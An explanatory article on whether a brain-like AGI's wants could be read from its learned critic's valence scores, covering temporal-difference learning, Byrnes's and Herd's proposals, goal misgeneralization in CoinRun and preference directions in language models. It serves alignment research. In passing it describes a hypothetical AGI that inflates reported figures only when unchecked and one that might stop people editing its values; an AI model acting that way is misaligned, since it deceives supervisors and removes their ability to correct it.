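# Reading what a brain-like AI wants from its learned value estimates

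## What is a learned critic, and why might it show what an agent wants?

In artificial intelligence, a critic is a learned function that estimates how well a situation or plan is likely to turn out. Critics are common in reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Many neuroscientists think the brain has something similar. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research, and Seth Herd, who has built computer models of the brain's decision circuits, think engineers may one day build artificial general intelligence (AGI) around learning algorithms like the brain's. AGI is a hypothetical AI that can do whatever human minds can do. Byrnes and Herd suggest that people might find out what a brain-like AGI wants by looking at its critic's scores.

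### Reward, value and the temporal-difference rule

Reward is a number that a fixed rule gives the agent at each step. For a program that plays the board game Go, the rule can be very short: +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for every move before the end. On its own that is a poor guide to playing, because the reward stays at 0 for the whole game. So the agent also learns a value function, V. The value of a situation s is an estimate of all the rewards still to come from there, with distant rewards counting for less:

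V(s) ≈ the expected total of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A winning position in the middle of a game has a reward of 0 and a high value. This value function is the critic. The part of the agent that selects actions is the actor, or policy.

The critic can't wait for the true total before it learns, since that may be hundreds of steps away. Temporal-difference learning gets around this by correcting each estimate with the estimate made one step later:

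V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The agent has moved from situation s to situation s′ and received reward r. The term in brackets is the prediction error, which is the reward the agent received, plus the reward it now expects, minus the reward it expected before the move. The learning rate α (alpha) sets how much of that error each update corrects.

Suppose a hungry mouse sees a red light, then hears a food hopper click, then gets a pellet worth a reward of 1. All values start at 0, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. On the first trial the light leads only to a click that has no value yet, so V(light) stays at 0. The pellet is a surprise, and it changes the value of the click:

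V(click) ← 0 + 0.5[1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0] = 0.5

On the second trial the light leads to a click that does have some value:

V(light) ← 0 + 0.5[0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0] = 0.225

The light has gained value even though it was followed directly by a click and not a pellet. After many trials, V(click) settles at 1 and V(light) at 0.9, and the pellet then produces no error. The actor can learn from the same error, repeating actions that came just before a positive error and dropping actions that came just before a negative one.

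The remaining component is a world model, which predicts what an action would lead to. An agent with a world model can compare actions before taking any of them. It predicts the next situation for each candidate action, gets the critic's score for that situation, and chooses the action with the highest score. A chess player who looks three moves ahead and then judges the position does roughly this. Combining a world model with learning from reward is called model-based reinforcement learning. Seth Herd (2023), in *Human preferences as RL critic values*, points out that AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, attaches its critic to the same network as its actor, so the critic can use everything the network has learned.

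In *[Valence series] 1. Introduction* (2023), Byrnes says the brain does model-based reinforcement learning, in a deliberately minimal sense. A child who expects a ball to bounce and sees that it doesn't will expect something different next time, so the child has a model and updates it. If the child wants a bouncy ball, they use that model to decide to pick another one. A child who drops a ball on their own foot to see what happens probably won't do it again, because they learn from reward. Byrnes doesn't think the brain runs any algorithm from the published literature, and the minimal claim doesn't require it to.

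### A part that learns and a part that steers

*[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* (2022) gives Byrnes's fuller picture, which divides the brain into two parts. The "Learning Subsystem" makes up more than 90% of the brain by volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. It contains the world model. Its output is random at first and becomes useful only through experience. The rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the "Steering Subsystem", which follows evolved rules encoded in the genome, such as getting goosebumps when cold, treating pain as bad, and treating eating as good when hungry. The rules that produce reward are the innate drives.

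On this view, a human and a squirrel have roughly similar learning machinery, and much of the difference in what they learn to do comes from what their brainstems reward. Without any reward, the machinery doesn't learn to do anything in particular. Byrnes writes in *new version of intro to brain like agi safety* (2026) that MuZero, another DeepMind game-playing program, would make random moves forever if its reward were fixed at 0.

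Researchers disagree about whether the cortex starts out empty. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2022), Byrnes counts the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly as a likely ally and evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby as opponents, since they think the cortex comes with innate modules. He points out that genetically identical fruit flies have different wiring in a region he compares to the cortex, which suggests that the fine connections are random and that whatever receives their signals has to learn what they mean. This is a decent argument, at least for flies. But he says his confidence comes mostly from years of assuming the hypothesis and finding that it kept giving him satisfying explanations, which is a good reason for him to keep using it but only a weak reason for others to accept it.

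An essay in the magazine Asterisk, by a researcher sympathetic to the theory, cites a 2023 study that found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This is consistent with the steering part of the brain having many special-purpose circuits, but it doesn't show that the cortex starts with nothing built in. The essay calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

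If Byrnes is right, though, the two parts are hard to connect. The steering circuits are fixed before birth, but a person learns concepts like debt or soy sauce later. No gene can specify which neurons will represent those concepts, so no innate rule can refer to those neurons. Yet people clearly find the thought of debt unpleasant.

Byrnes's solution is a set of learned intermediaries called "Thought Assessors", which he places mostly in the striatum. Each one takes the current thought as input and learns to predict one signal from the steering circuits, such as salivation, goosebumps or crying. There may be hundreds of them. The critic is the one that predicts whether the steering circuits will rate the thought as good or bad overall.

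A "thought" here is whatever configuration of concepts is active at the moment, whether the person is seeing, remembering, imagining or planning something. The textbook critic above scored the situation the mouse was actually in. Byrnes's critic can also score a situation that exists only in the agent's head, and the hope of reading an agent's wants from its critic depends on this ability.

### From a bite of cake to a plan

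Byrnes gives the example of someone eating prinsesstårta, a Swedish cream cake, for the first time. Their cortex already has a concept of the cake and of eating it. When they take a bite, taste signals go to the cortex, which uses them to improve the world model, and to the brainstem, where innate circuits respond with salivation, hormones and a strongly positive rating. The Thought Assessors had predicted a milder response, so the brainstem's response serves as a correction, and the assessors adjust their weights on the concepts active at that moment, chiefly "myself eating prinsesstårta".

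After the bite, a learned function responds to the idea of the cake. Until then, only a fixed circuit had responded strongly to the cake, and it was responding to the taste.

Two years later the same person idly thinks of prinsesstårta. The concept becomes active, the critic's estimate rises a little, and the thought lingers. It may lead to a vague plan to have some at an upcoming birthday, then to a definite plan, then to a phone call to the bakery. Each of these thoughts tends to come shortly before the next, and the last ones come shortly before actual cake, so temporal-difference learning passes value back along the chain, as it did from the click to the light. A firm plan ends up scoring higher than a vague one, and a vague one higher than a daydream. Higher-scoring thoughts tend to replace lower-scoring ones, so the person moves from daydreaming about the cake to planning for it and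 calling the bakery.

Byrnes admits that he has no rigorous model of this last stage. A reader objected that vividly imagining a mouthful of cake activates the cake concept more than looking up a cash machine does, even though looking up the cash machine is more likely to lead to cake, since it is the first step towards buying eggs and milk. Byrnes rewrote the passage in January 2026. He now holds that the cortex must contain some signals that distinguish actual plans from fantasies, and that the assessors learn to use them, but he doesn't specify what the signals are. This is fairly plausible. However, anyone who wants to infer goals from scores will need to tell a daydream from an intention, and the theory doesn't yet explain how.

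### Valence

Byrnes calls the score that keeps or discards a thought "valence". In *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity* (2023) he defines it as a function from a thought, in a particular person's brain, to a single real number. Suppose someone thinks "I could open the window". If the thought's valence is positive, it stays and gets stronger, and the person may well open the window. If it is negative, the brain drops the thought and comes up with another, partly at random. Byrnes compares this to a swimming bacterium, which keeps going while things improve and tumbles off in a random direction when they don't.

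Valence belongs to thoughts, not to the things they are about. For the same person on the same evening, "I will go to the gym and keep my New Year's resolution" can have positive valence while "I will go to the loud, cold, smelly gym" has negative valence, so going to the gym has no valence of its own. Someone who thinks the moon is cool still experiences the coolness as a property of the moon. On Byrnes's account, their valence function has only learned a rule of thumb that adds to a thought's score when the "moon" concept is active.

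People can also imagine a valence. Someone can picture being thrilled by a lottery win while feeling only mildly pleased by the thought. The imagined thrill is part of the thought, as another prediction of the world model, while the real valence is the signal that acts on the thought. Anyone trying to read the real valence has to avoid reading the imagined one instead. Valence in this sense also has more to do with motivation than with pleasure.

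Byrnes calls valence a mixture of reward and value. Usually the steering circuits have no information of their own about whether a thought is promising, so they pass on the critic's guess. When they do have information, such as pain or the taste of sugar, they override the guess, and the override trains the critic. The critic's output and the actual valence are therefore separate signals that often but not always match.

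Byrnes also thinks the brain's critic estimates something closer to the next override, whenever that may come, than to the textbook critic's sum of future rewards. In hindsight, a stubbed toe that hurts for 40 seconds doesn't seem twice as bad as one that hurts for 20, though under a simple sum it should. In Go the two estimates are the same, because the only reward comes at the end. In general they differ, so anyone reading the scores would need to know which kind they are.

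### What neuroscientists accept, and what they dispute

The best-supported part of this account concerns dopamine, a chemical messenger that certain midbrain neurons release. In the classic experiments, as Herd describes them, a light comes on exactly three seconds before a hungry mouse gets a food pellet. Over many trials, the dopamine response to the light grows and the response to the pellet fades. If food follows the light only half the time, each response is about half the size.

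Those are the prediction errors from the worked example. Before the light, the mouse has no particular reason to expect food, so the value is near 0. After training, the light produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0 = 0.81, and the pellet produces none. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (2025) treats the match between short dopamine bursts and the temporal-difference error as the standard view, and proposes a circuit that could compute the error. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, rank the idea among the most influential in neuroscience but add that it is "not without controversy".

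The recent paper *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* challenges the learning rule itself. It reports that, across many conditions, how much mice learned from each pairing of light and food was proportional to the time between rewards. When rewards are ten times further apart, each pairing teaches about ten times as much, so the total learned in an hour is the same. With a fixed α, however, every pairing corrects the same fraction of the error, so twenty pairings in an hour should teach a mouse much more than two. One could patch the temporal-difference rule by letting α grow with the time between rewards, but nothing in the rule explains why it should.

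The experimenters explain the result with a model of retrospective learning. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* describes one such model, ANCCR, in which the animal works backwards from a reward to the earlier event that caused it. In this model, dopamine carries a signal about cause and association rather than a prediction error.

A milder challenge is that dopamine does signal an error, but not the classic one. *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* (2025) looked at dopamine in one part of the striatum while animals chose between left and right. The signal there matched the reward minus only the part of the prediction that came from the stimulus. Suppose an animal expects a reward of 0.7, with 0.5 based on what it sees and 0.2 on general habit, and then receives 1. The classic error is 0.3, and the partial one is 0.5. According to Asterisk,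 fruit flies have around 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each sending signals to its own compartment of the fly's learning centre. So a single critic with a single error looks like a simplification, even for insects.

Another complication, which Herd thinks could matter for AI safety, is that dopamine responses scale with recent experience. Four pellets produce a large response in an animal that has never had more than four, but only about 4/10 of that response in an animal that has recently had ten. If a critic works like this, a score from last month may not be comparable with a score from today.

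Another limitation is that nearly all the precise recordings come from animals making short, easy predictions about rewards such as food pellets, which are far simpler than human preferences. Herd proposes that the same system handles abstractions, so that when someone says they value freedom, their concept of freedom triggers dopamine release. Brain scans of people receiving money or social approval are consistent with this, as he says, but they don't demonstrate it.

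The dispute matters for the forecast that a *brain-like* AGI would have one critic whose scores cover everything it cares about. The neuroscience makes this forecast reasonable but doesn't establish it. Engineers can build a critic with the temporal-difference rule regardless of how mice learn, and many have.

### A small output on a vast model

The case for looking at the critic is that it is smaller and better labelled than the world model. If Byrnes is right about learning from scratch, a brain-like AGI's world model will be enormous and unlabelled, and no person will have designed it. In his post on learning from scratch, he warns against relying on people to decipher it. Some entries may be impossible to explain, like the hunches of a good salesperson. There would be millions of entries, they would keep changing as the system learned, and a company that kept pausing its AGI to check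 them would lose ground to a competitor that didn't.

The critic outputs a single number, and people know what signal it was learning to predict, so they can read +0.8 as good and −0.8 as bad without further decoding. The number also bears directly on what the agent will do next, at least if valence plays the role Byrnes describes. Herd argues that such a critic would be a much simpler interface than the representations and habits in the rest of the system, and he imagines a readout of how strongly the agent will pursue whatever it is thinking about.

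A score of +0.8 shows that the current thought appeals to the agent, but not what the thought is about. That content is in the unlabelled part, and Herd concedes that someone would still have to decode the relevant concepts there or find a way to call them up on purpose.

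## How would a valence readout work, and who proposes it?

A valence readout would store each valence score with a copy of the thought that received it. Anyone who collected enough of these pairs could compare them and infer what the agent wants. Herd and Byrnes, a research fellow at the nonprofit Astera Institute, describe the parts of such a readout but not a full procedure, though it is fairly clear how the parts would fit together.

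### Recording thoughts and their scores

While a brain-like AGI was running, a program could save the pattern of activity in each thought along with its valence, for thousands of thoughts. Many of these would come up as the AGI worked, but people could also prompt specific ones. In *Human preferences as RL critic values*, Herd imagines prompting a system to think about helping humans get what they want. The next step, probably the hardest, would be to work out which concepts were active in each thought. People could then compare thoughts that differ in a single concept to see how the valence changes.

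Suppose an AGI designs solar cells and reports their efficiency to a supervisor, who wants to know whether it is honest. Its training record can't settle this. As Byrnes points out in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem*, many different value functions can fit the same history of rewards. If the AGI was punished for lying, it may have learned a low value for lying or only for getting caught. So the supervisor records the scores of four thoughts (the numbers are invented):

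| Thought | Supervisor will check | Nobody will check |
|---|---|---|
| Report the true figure | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Report an inflated figure | −0.6 | +0.5 |

Inflating the figure lowers the score by 1.0 when the supervisor will check it and raises the score by 0.1 when nobody will. This AGI is averse to getting caught but has little aversion to lying. As long as the supervisor checks every figure, it will behave just like an honest AGI, even though their scores differ.

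With a large collection of thoughts, a regression could also estimate how much each concept raises or lowers the score when the others stay fixed. Engineers with access to the critic's internals might look directly at the weights that connect a concept to the critic's output.

Logging an AGI's thoughts while it works would mostly show what it likes, because in Byrnes's theory thoughts with negative valence don't last. In *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity* he concedes that someone who dislikes a possible future may just stop thinking about it or imagine a better one instead. For example, a person who finds it demotivating to imagine their enemies winning a war can imagine beating them. A supervisor who wants to confirm that an AGI is averse to hurting people might therefore find hardly any thoughts about hurting people in the log, which is a good reason to prompt some on purpose.

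Byrnes's account of human values suggests why an AGI's answer about what it wants might mislead even if the AGI isn't lying, although asking would be easier than using a readout. When a smoker says "I'm going to quit", they are mostly thinking about saying it, and the valence of that thought depends a lot on how they and their listeners will feel about the words. The thought of lighting a cigarette an hour later has its own valence, which may be strongly positive. A readout could record both valences. Prompting an AGI to think about something may still cause a milder version of this problem, because an AGI that knows someone is asking is no longer thinking only about the subject of the question.

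### Plans, concepts and drives

The table above gives scores for whole plans. One could also look for the score of a single concept, such as "inflated figure", or split a score by the innate drives behind it. Byrnes thinks only a whole plan's score is a meaningful judgement about what to do or what should happen.

An agent can carry out a plan, and it can try to bring about or prevent a future it imagines. The valence of a plan is the brain's evaluation of that plan. If the thought of a sandwich for dinner has positive valence, then the more specific thought of walking to a particular restaurant for a sandwich will probably have positive valence too, because it includes the sandwich. The person then gets up and goes to the restaurant.

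Byrnes calls valence a snap verdict because it can change when the person notices another aspect of the plan, as happened with the loud, cold gym. People can change their minds by thinking longer, but on his view that just means having more thoughts, each with its own snap verdict. If so, the brain has no separate, more considered score that a readout could measure. A single reading of a plan would then be weak evidence of what an agent wants, and people would need to take readings of the same plan under several descriptions.

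A concept such as "the moon" differs from a plan because nobody can carry it out or bring it about. Asking whether the moon is good or bad therefore doesn't make much sense, even though people do have an answer. On Byrnes's account, that answer is only the critic's learned rule of thumb about the moon, which contributes to its evaluations of plans but isn't itself such an evaluation.

In the solar-cell example, inflating the figure lowers the score by 0.45 when averaged over the two columns. A supervisor who read only the value of the concept would conclude that the AGI dislikes inflating figures, but that would be false when nobody is checking.

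Byrnes describes a friend who tends to agree with him on specific questions of economic policy, yet the concept "capitalism" has strongly negative valence for the friend and positive valence for Byrnes. They also disagree about what counts as capitalism, which mostly cancels out the difference in valence. A readout would therefore show them much closer in their reactions to actual policies than in their valence for the concept.

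Concepts also pick up valence somewhat haphazardly. Opening Twitter becomes appealing because it often leads to a notification that someone liked a post. Byrnes thinks that someone who repeatedly alternates between thinking about their New Year's resolution and thinking about the noise of the gym will probably find the resolution a bit less motivating and the noise a bit less unpleasant, even without going to the gym.

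Still, the values of concepts would be worth reading. A brain needs some way to judge new plans, and Byrnes says these rules of thumb are all it has. A plan can be scored only after the agent has thought of it or people have thought to ask about it. Safety researchers worry most about plans nobody has thought of yet, and the values of concepts offer at least a rough forecast for those. Byrnes also relies on the values of concepts when he defines "inner alignment", the match between an AGI's learned values and its built-in reward. He asks whether the concepts with positive valence line up with the courses of action that would satisfy the innate drives.

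Turning those values into a forecast requires a rule for combining them. Byrnes suggests that the valence of a thought is roughly a weighted average of the valences of its parts. This rule fails for the solar-cell AGI unless "getting caught" counts as a separate part.

The remaining option is to split a score by drive. If several innate drives contribute to the reward, engineers could train a separate critic head for each contribution. A plan that scores +0.6 might get +0.5 from a curiosity drive and +0.1 from a drive to help people. This would work even if nobody could decode the plan, and even if the plan were many steps removed from anything the drives reward directly.

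However, innate drives are different from goals. Byrnes describes drives as little machines that put out certain signals in certain situations, whereas a goal such as getting out of debt is made of concepts the person has learned. He thinks the wish to see justice for the oppressed comes ultimately from social drives such as compassion, revenge and status. The same drives presumably produce many less admirable wishes. A readout that traced a plan to "social drives" would rule out hunger as the motive, but it wouldn't show whether the plan was meant to bring about justice or to humiliate a rival.

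### Herd's case for the critic

Herd arrives at the readout by way of human preferences, which he suggests are largely the outputs of a critic. When people talk about their values, he suggests, they may mean almost exactly what "value" means in reinforcement learning, an estimate of future reward. He applies this to grand values like freedom and to minor subgoals, such as writing one function in a larger program. He thinks these may lie on a continuum, differing in how much value the critic assigns them and in which contexts.

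Herd's argument relies heavily on subgoals. A programmer who decides to break a problem into pieces doesn't imagine the whole chain of events from there to a salary and a meal, so they need some other sign that the intermediate step is promising. Herd thinks the critic provides it, and that a critic able to assign value to any concept a person has learned helps explain why humans can solve problems with so many steps. He credits the same idea to the neuroscientist Read Montague, who calls it a human superpower that people can treat essentially anything as a source of reward.

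Herd points to an experiment in which monkeys' dopamine neurons responded when the animals were about to learn something about an upcoming drink of water, although the information couldn't change the drink's size or likelihood. The critic apparently assigns value to information as well as to water. This is only a small step towards abstraction, because the information is about a drink the monkey is waiting for.

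He also raises a problem. If the thought of freedom releases dopamine, a person could sit at home all day thinking about freedom and never do anything. He answers that a critic can learn to distinguish an imagined outcome from a plan that would really produce it. Rodents can learn that a red light predicts food except when a blue light is also on, so their critics can learn exceptions. His answer is therefore possible, but distinguishing a daydream from a plan seems much harder than learning this exception.

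The appeal for AI safety is that developers could inspect the critic and adjust it, rather than rewarding an AGI's behaviour and then guessing what it had learned. Herd adds that a powerful critic should also make an AGI more capable, so developers would have reasons besides safety to build one. If he is right, safety researchers wouldn't need to persuade anyone to accept a slower or weaker system for the sake of a readout.

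Herd acknowledges that people would still have to decide what they want an AGI to value, and that its values might shift once it was out of their control. The AGI would also be highly agentic, meaning that it would pursue goals on its own. Herd calls such systems a terrible idea but thinks they are inevitable. One reader objected that a critic only nudges the rest of the system towards good behaviour, and Herd conceded part of the point.

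### Changing the values instead of reading them

Herd envisions the adjustment as a "set value to max" button. People would prompt the AGI to think about something, such as human flourishing, then press the button to strengthen every connection from the active concepts to the critic. Byrnes describes a similar operation in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (2023), using the moon as an introductory example.

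Suppose someone becomes completely convinced that the moon is the best thing there is, because the person they admire most told them so. They will spend more time looking at the moon, may collect moon-themed trading cards or volunteer for a NASA mission, and will strongly oppose any plan to blow the moon up. On Byrnes's account, all of this follows from one change to their value function, which now gives a very high score to thoughts involving the moon. The trading cards score well without any separate teaching because thinking about them involves thinking about the moon.

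Byrnes's plan is to do the same to an AGI:

1. Train the AGI until it understands the phrase "human flourishing", as it must if it is to follow what people say.
2. Find the pattern in its world model that corresponds to the concept.
3. Set the value of that pattern extremely high, and perhaps set the value of everything else to zero.

Step 2 is itself a readout problem. Engineers could watch which neurons become active when someone in a video says "human flourishing", but they might pick out the concept of a person saying those words instead of the concept of human flourishing. Timing is also difficult, because the edit has to come after the AGI understands the concept but before it is willing and able to stop people from editing it. Byrnes hopes there will be a gap between those two points, and that keeping the AGI isolated during training might help.

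Setting everything else to zero could make the AGI incompetent. It might let its battery run down, because the thought of recharging would have no appeal. A perfect planner could work out each time that recharging will eventually serve human flourishing, but Byrnes doubts that any real agent could manage this for every useful habit. He suggests letting the old values fade gradually while ordinary learning builds up new ones for whatever turns out to promote flourishing. This seems sensible, but the AGI would soon have many positive values that nobody chose.

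Another worry is that the AGI would convince itself that everyone is already flourishing. Byrnes replies that it would have to plan to deceive itself, and the critic would score that plan using the AGI's current values. Similarly, someone who loves the moon wouldn't agree to be hypnotised into believing that a paper circle on their ceiling is the moon. This is a good answer for planned self-deception, but it doesn't cover the case where the AGI's concept of flourishing changes as it learns more about the world. Byrnes says people would have no control over where the concept ends up in that case.

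He chose human flourishing as an example partly because it has visible instances in the world. The concept of the AGI's own sincere helpfulness would be harder to find, although making the AGI value it might sound safer. People would have to catch the AGI being sincerely helpful, and they can't tell from its actions alone whether it is sincere or has a bad motive.

Byrnes has no strong reason to believe that the plan would or wouldn't work. It is what he would propose if someone published a dangerous brain-like algorithm tomorrow and people had to act quickly. He counts a future much better than the present as a good outcome, and says he has no plan with any hope of reaching the best possible future. He understands Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to be more pessimistic, with at least 90% confidence that developers wouldn't get anywhere near the goal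 they intended. Byrnes has since described himself as mildly sceptical of the plan, though he goes back and forth.

Editing would also let people check a readout. If a concept appears to add 0.3 to a plan's score, engineers could raise the concept's value in a copy of the agent and see whether the copy starts making more plans that involve it. If it doesn't, they have probably misidentified the concept, or the critic has less influence over the agent than Byrnes and Herd believe. In principle, people could try this on small, harmless agents long before anyone builds an AGI.

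### Are human values in the critic at all?

Beren Millidge, a researcher with a background in neuroscience and machine learning, thinks human values are mostly in the world model. His account draws on Byrnes's work, and he describes it as speculative and almost certainly wrong in many of its details. He thinks values are mainly concepts that people learn through language and that get their content from their associations with other concepts. Reward learning can attach positive or negative valence to these concepts, but Millidge thinks the concepts are only loosely tied to innate drives and can guide behaviour independently of them.

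Millidge starts from hunger and thirst, which produce strong rewards that guide what a person does. Once those needs are met, the rewards become sparse and don't favour any particular action, yet the person still has to choose how to spend the day. He suggests that the prefrontal cortex then takes a concept from the world model, such as fairness, and plans towards it by repeatedly prompting the world model with it. This would help explain why a conversation or a move to a new culture can change someone's values, and why people often act against the values they profess.

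Byrnes can explain much of the same behaviour. He likes to define a person's "values" as whatever they say their values are when asked. He isn't surprised when these have little influence on the person's actions, which he attributes to their desires. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what to call a value.

Byrnes also argues that reasoning can't motivate anyone without help from valence. He imagines telling someone that they ought to wear trousers with an even number of belt loops, because an odd number would be bad. They aren't persuaded, because nothing he has said appeals to them. If he tells them that some principle will bring justice to the oppressed, they may start to listen, because that idea already has positive valence for them. On this view, a value learned from culture has to acquire valence before it affects behaviour, and a readout would register it wherever it came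 from.

This reply is fairly convincing about detecting such values, but it doesn't help much with understanding them. Two people may both score "fairness" at +0.7 when one associates it with equal shares and the other with keeping what one has earned, so the score alone can't be used to distinguish them. Millidge and Byrnes agree that the associations are in the world model. Byrnes describes the Thought Assessors as a window into it, but worries they may be "a rather small, foggy, and distorted window".

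## Does the critic's verdict drive what the agent does?

A valence readout can reveal an agent's motives only if the critic's scores help select the agent's actions. In some existing systems they don't, because the critic is used only in training.

### What the critic does in different designs

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a widely used method for training an actor using a critic. During training, the actor learns from the critic's prediction errors which actions to repeat and which to drop. Once training ends, the actor picks actions by itself, so engineers could delete the critic without changing the agent's behaviour.

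AlphaZero, by contrast, uses its critic while it plays. Before each move it runs hundreds of simulated lines of play. In each simulation it repeatedly picks the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

until it reaches a position it hasn't looked at yet. The critic scores that position, and the program averages the score into Q for every move that led there. P is the actor's probability for the move, N is the number of simulations that have reached the current position, n is how many of those tried this move, and c is a constant. The second term favours moves that the actor likes and the search has rarely tried. It shrinks as n grows, so the critic's scores count for more as the search goes on. The program then plays the move it tried most often.

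Suppose the actor gives move A a probability of 0.8 and move B a probability of 0.2, while the critic's scores average 0.1 after A and 0.5 after B. With c = 1, roughly 80 of the first 100 simulations go to B, so the program plays B even though the actor gave A the higher probability. If someone swaps the critic's two scores and leaves the actor unchanged, more than 90 go to A. The actor still has a lot of influence, because the search may never try a move to which the actor gives a very low probability.

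MuZero searches in much the same way but uses a learned world model instead of the rules of the game. TD-MPC, a method for controlling simulated robots, samples many short sequences of actions and uses its world model to predict a few steps ahead. It scores each sequence by adding the predicted rewards for those steps to the critic's estimate of the final situation. After refining the best sequences, it carries out the first action and plans again. The critic therefore affects only how the agent values what happens after the last planned step, and a separate reward model covers the steps before that.

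Dreamer also has a world model, but uses it to train the actor. The world model generates imagined sequences of events, the critic scores them, and the actor learns to choose actions that lead to high scores. When the agent acts, the actor usually chooses alone. So an agent can have a world model and a critic that scores imagined futures, as Byrnes expects of a brain-like AGI, without using that critic before it acts.

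In Byrnes's theory, valence affects both which plan the agent carries out and what it keeps thinking about. That would give the critic more influence than it has in any of these programs, although the innate drives can still override it.

| Design | What the critic does when the agent acts | Effect of changing only the critic |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Nothing | None until the actor trains again |
| Dreamer | Usually nothing | None until the actor trains again |
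| AlphaZero, MuZero | Scores positions reached in the search | Immediate, among moves the search tries |
| TD-MPC | Scores the end of each short plan | Immediate, for consequences beyond the planned steps |
| Byrnes's model of the brain | Supplies most of the valence of each thought | Immediate, except where innate drives override it |

### An actor and a critic with different goals

An actor that learns from a critic can end up with a different goal from the critic's, as Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) found in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used PPO to train agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gave a reward of 10, and nothing else gave any reward. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

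When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its designers rewarded.

The researchers then averaged the critic's output over 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The value was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

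Next they made the end wall permeable. The critic's value peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, so an agent guided by those values should have stopped there, or come back after passing through. Instead, the agents went through the wall and kept moving right all 114 times they reached it. The actor had learned to move right, the critic had learned to give a high value to being at the wall, and neither had learned to go for the coin.

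Langosco and colleagues conclude that actors and critics have different inductive biases, so they tend to learn different patterns from the same experience. Discounting may be one reason. With γ = 0.99, the correct value is 10 when the next step reaches the coin and about 6 when the coin is 51 steps away. The critic therefore has to estimate how close the agent is to the end, and the wall is a good sign of that. The actor should mostly move right in both places, so it has less need to detect the wall.

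By comparing this critic's value estimates for images with and without a coin, developers could have discovered that the coin hardly mattered before they moved it. But the estimates would also have led them to predict, wrongly, that the agent would stop at the wall. This result comes from one game and one training method, and PPO doesn't use the critic to choose actions after training, so the result doesn't show how often a planning agent would act against its critic's value estimates.

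More varied training helps. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of training levels, the agents went for it much more reliably. Researchers can also concentrate training on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that this makes agents in simple grid worlds more robust to goal misgeneralization, though they don't always learn the ideal policy. Varied training should also bring what the actor pursues closer to what the critic values, since fewer substitutes for the real goal would fit all the levels.

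A planning agent should follow its critic more closely, including when the critic is wrong. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) similarly argues that if an agent plans with a biased learned model of reward, improving its predictions can make it pursue the wrong goal more competently. Such an agent would be more dangerous than the CoinRun agent, but its critic's scores would better predict its next actions.

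### Is the critic only a curriculum?

One reader of Herd's post on human preferences objected that a critic is more like a curriculum than a statement of goals. Heroin would strongly excite the reader's reward system, yet they don't prefer it or plan to get any. In the reader's view, the critic steers the actor toward something slightly better, then something better still, until the actor has learned useful habits of mind. The critic can do this without initially representing what is best, and evolution didn't need people to value each nudge for its own sake. Anyone who studied only the reader's reward circuitry would conclude that they value heroin, because the fact that they don't is stored in the actor.

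Herd agreed that the actor controls a lot of behaviour, but pointed out that the critic trained the actor, so the critic still controls that behaviour indirectly, apart from errors in generalisation. He also thinks the critic controls behaviour directly whenever someone predicts the outcome of a plan before acting. A person who doesn't think about the consequences may decide to take heroin because it will feel wonderful. A person who also imagines withdrawal will include the critic's very negative score for that part, and the total may favour not taking it. Herd would expect addiction to change both the actor and the critic, probably the critic first.

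The heroin example is a better argument against reading the innate drives than against reading the critic. Taking heroin would set off a strong innate response, but the reader already finds the thought of getting it unappealing, and a valence readout would record their response to that thought. The wider objection does apply to PPO, where the actor keeps what it has learned after training and no longer uses the critic.

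Herd's exception for errors in generalisation is also large. The CoinRun agents made such an error when they ran through the wall, and people would want a readout mainly for unfamiliar situations like that one. How much the objection matters for a brain-like AGI therefore depends on how often the AGI would evaluate plans rather than act on trained responses such as habits. Herd estimates that the critic governs the vast majority of mammalian behaviour, but he gives no measurement to support this.

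### Value signals inside language models

Ordinary language models don't use a separate critic when they write, but several research teams have looked for internal activity that does a similar job. They first find a direction, a pattern of activity that gets stronger when, for example, the model processes a task it tends to choose. This shows only a correlation, so they then use a method called steering, in which they add the pattern to the model's activity or subtract it and see whether the model's choices change.

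Some of the largest effects come from Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They gave Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, many pairs of tasks and recorded which task it carried out. They used these choices to calculate a score for each task, and found a direction in the model's activations that predicted the scores of new tasks with a correlation of about 0.87. When they added this direction to the activations for one task's text and subtracted it from those for the other, the model chose the first task about 99% of the time. When they reversed the signs, it chose the first task about 1% of the time. A random direction of the same strength had no effect.

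Steering worked best at layer 23, but the direction best predicted preferences in new contexts at layer 32, where steering had much less effect. The model may therefore make a choice at an earlier layer than the one where that choice is easiest to predict. The readings also depended on the character the model was playing, so a reading taken in one role may be a poor guide to the model's preferences in another. Harmless tasks got higher readings than harmful ones when the model played the ordinary assistant, and lower readings when it was told to play an evil character.

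The size of the effect also varies a lot with the set-up. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier write-up of the same work, reported a shift of only about 17% on a set of borderline tasks.

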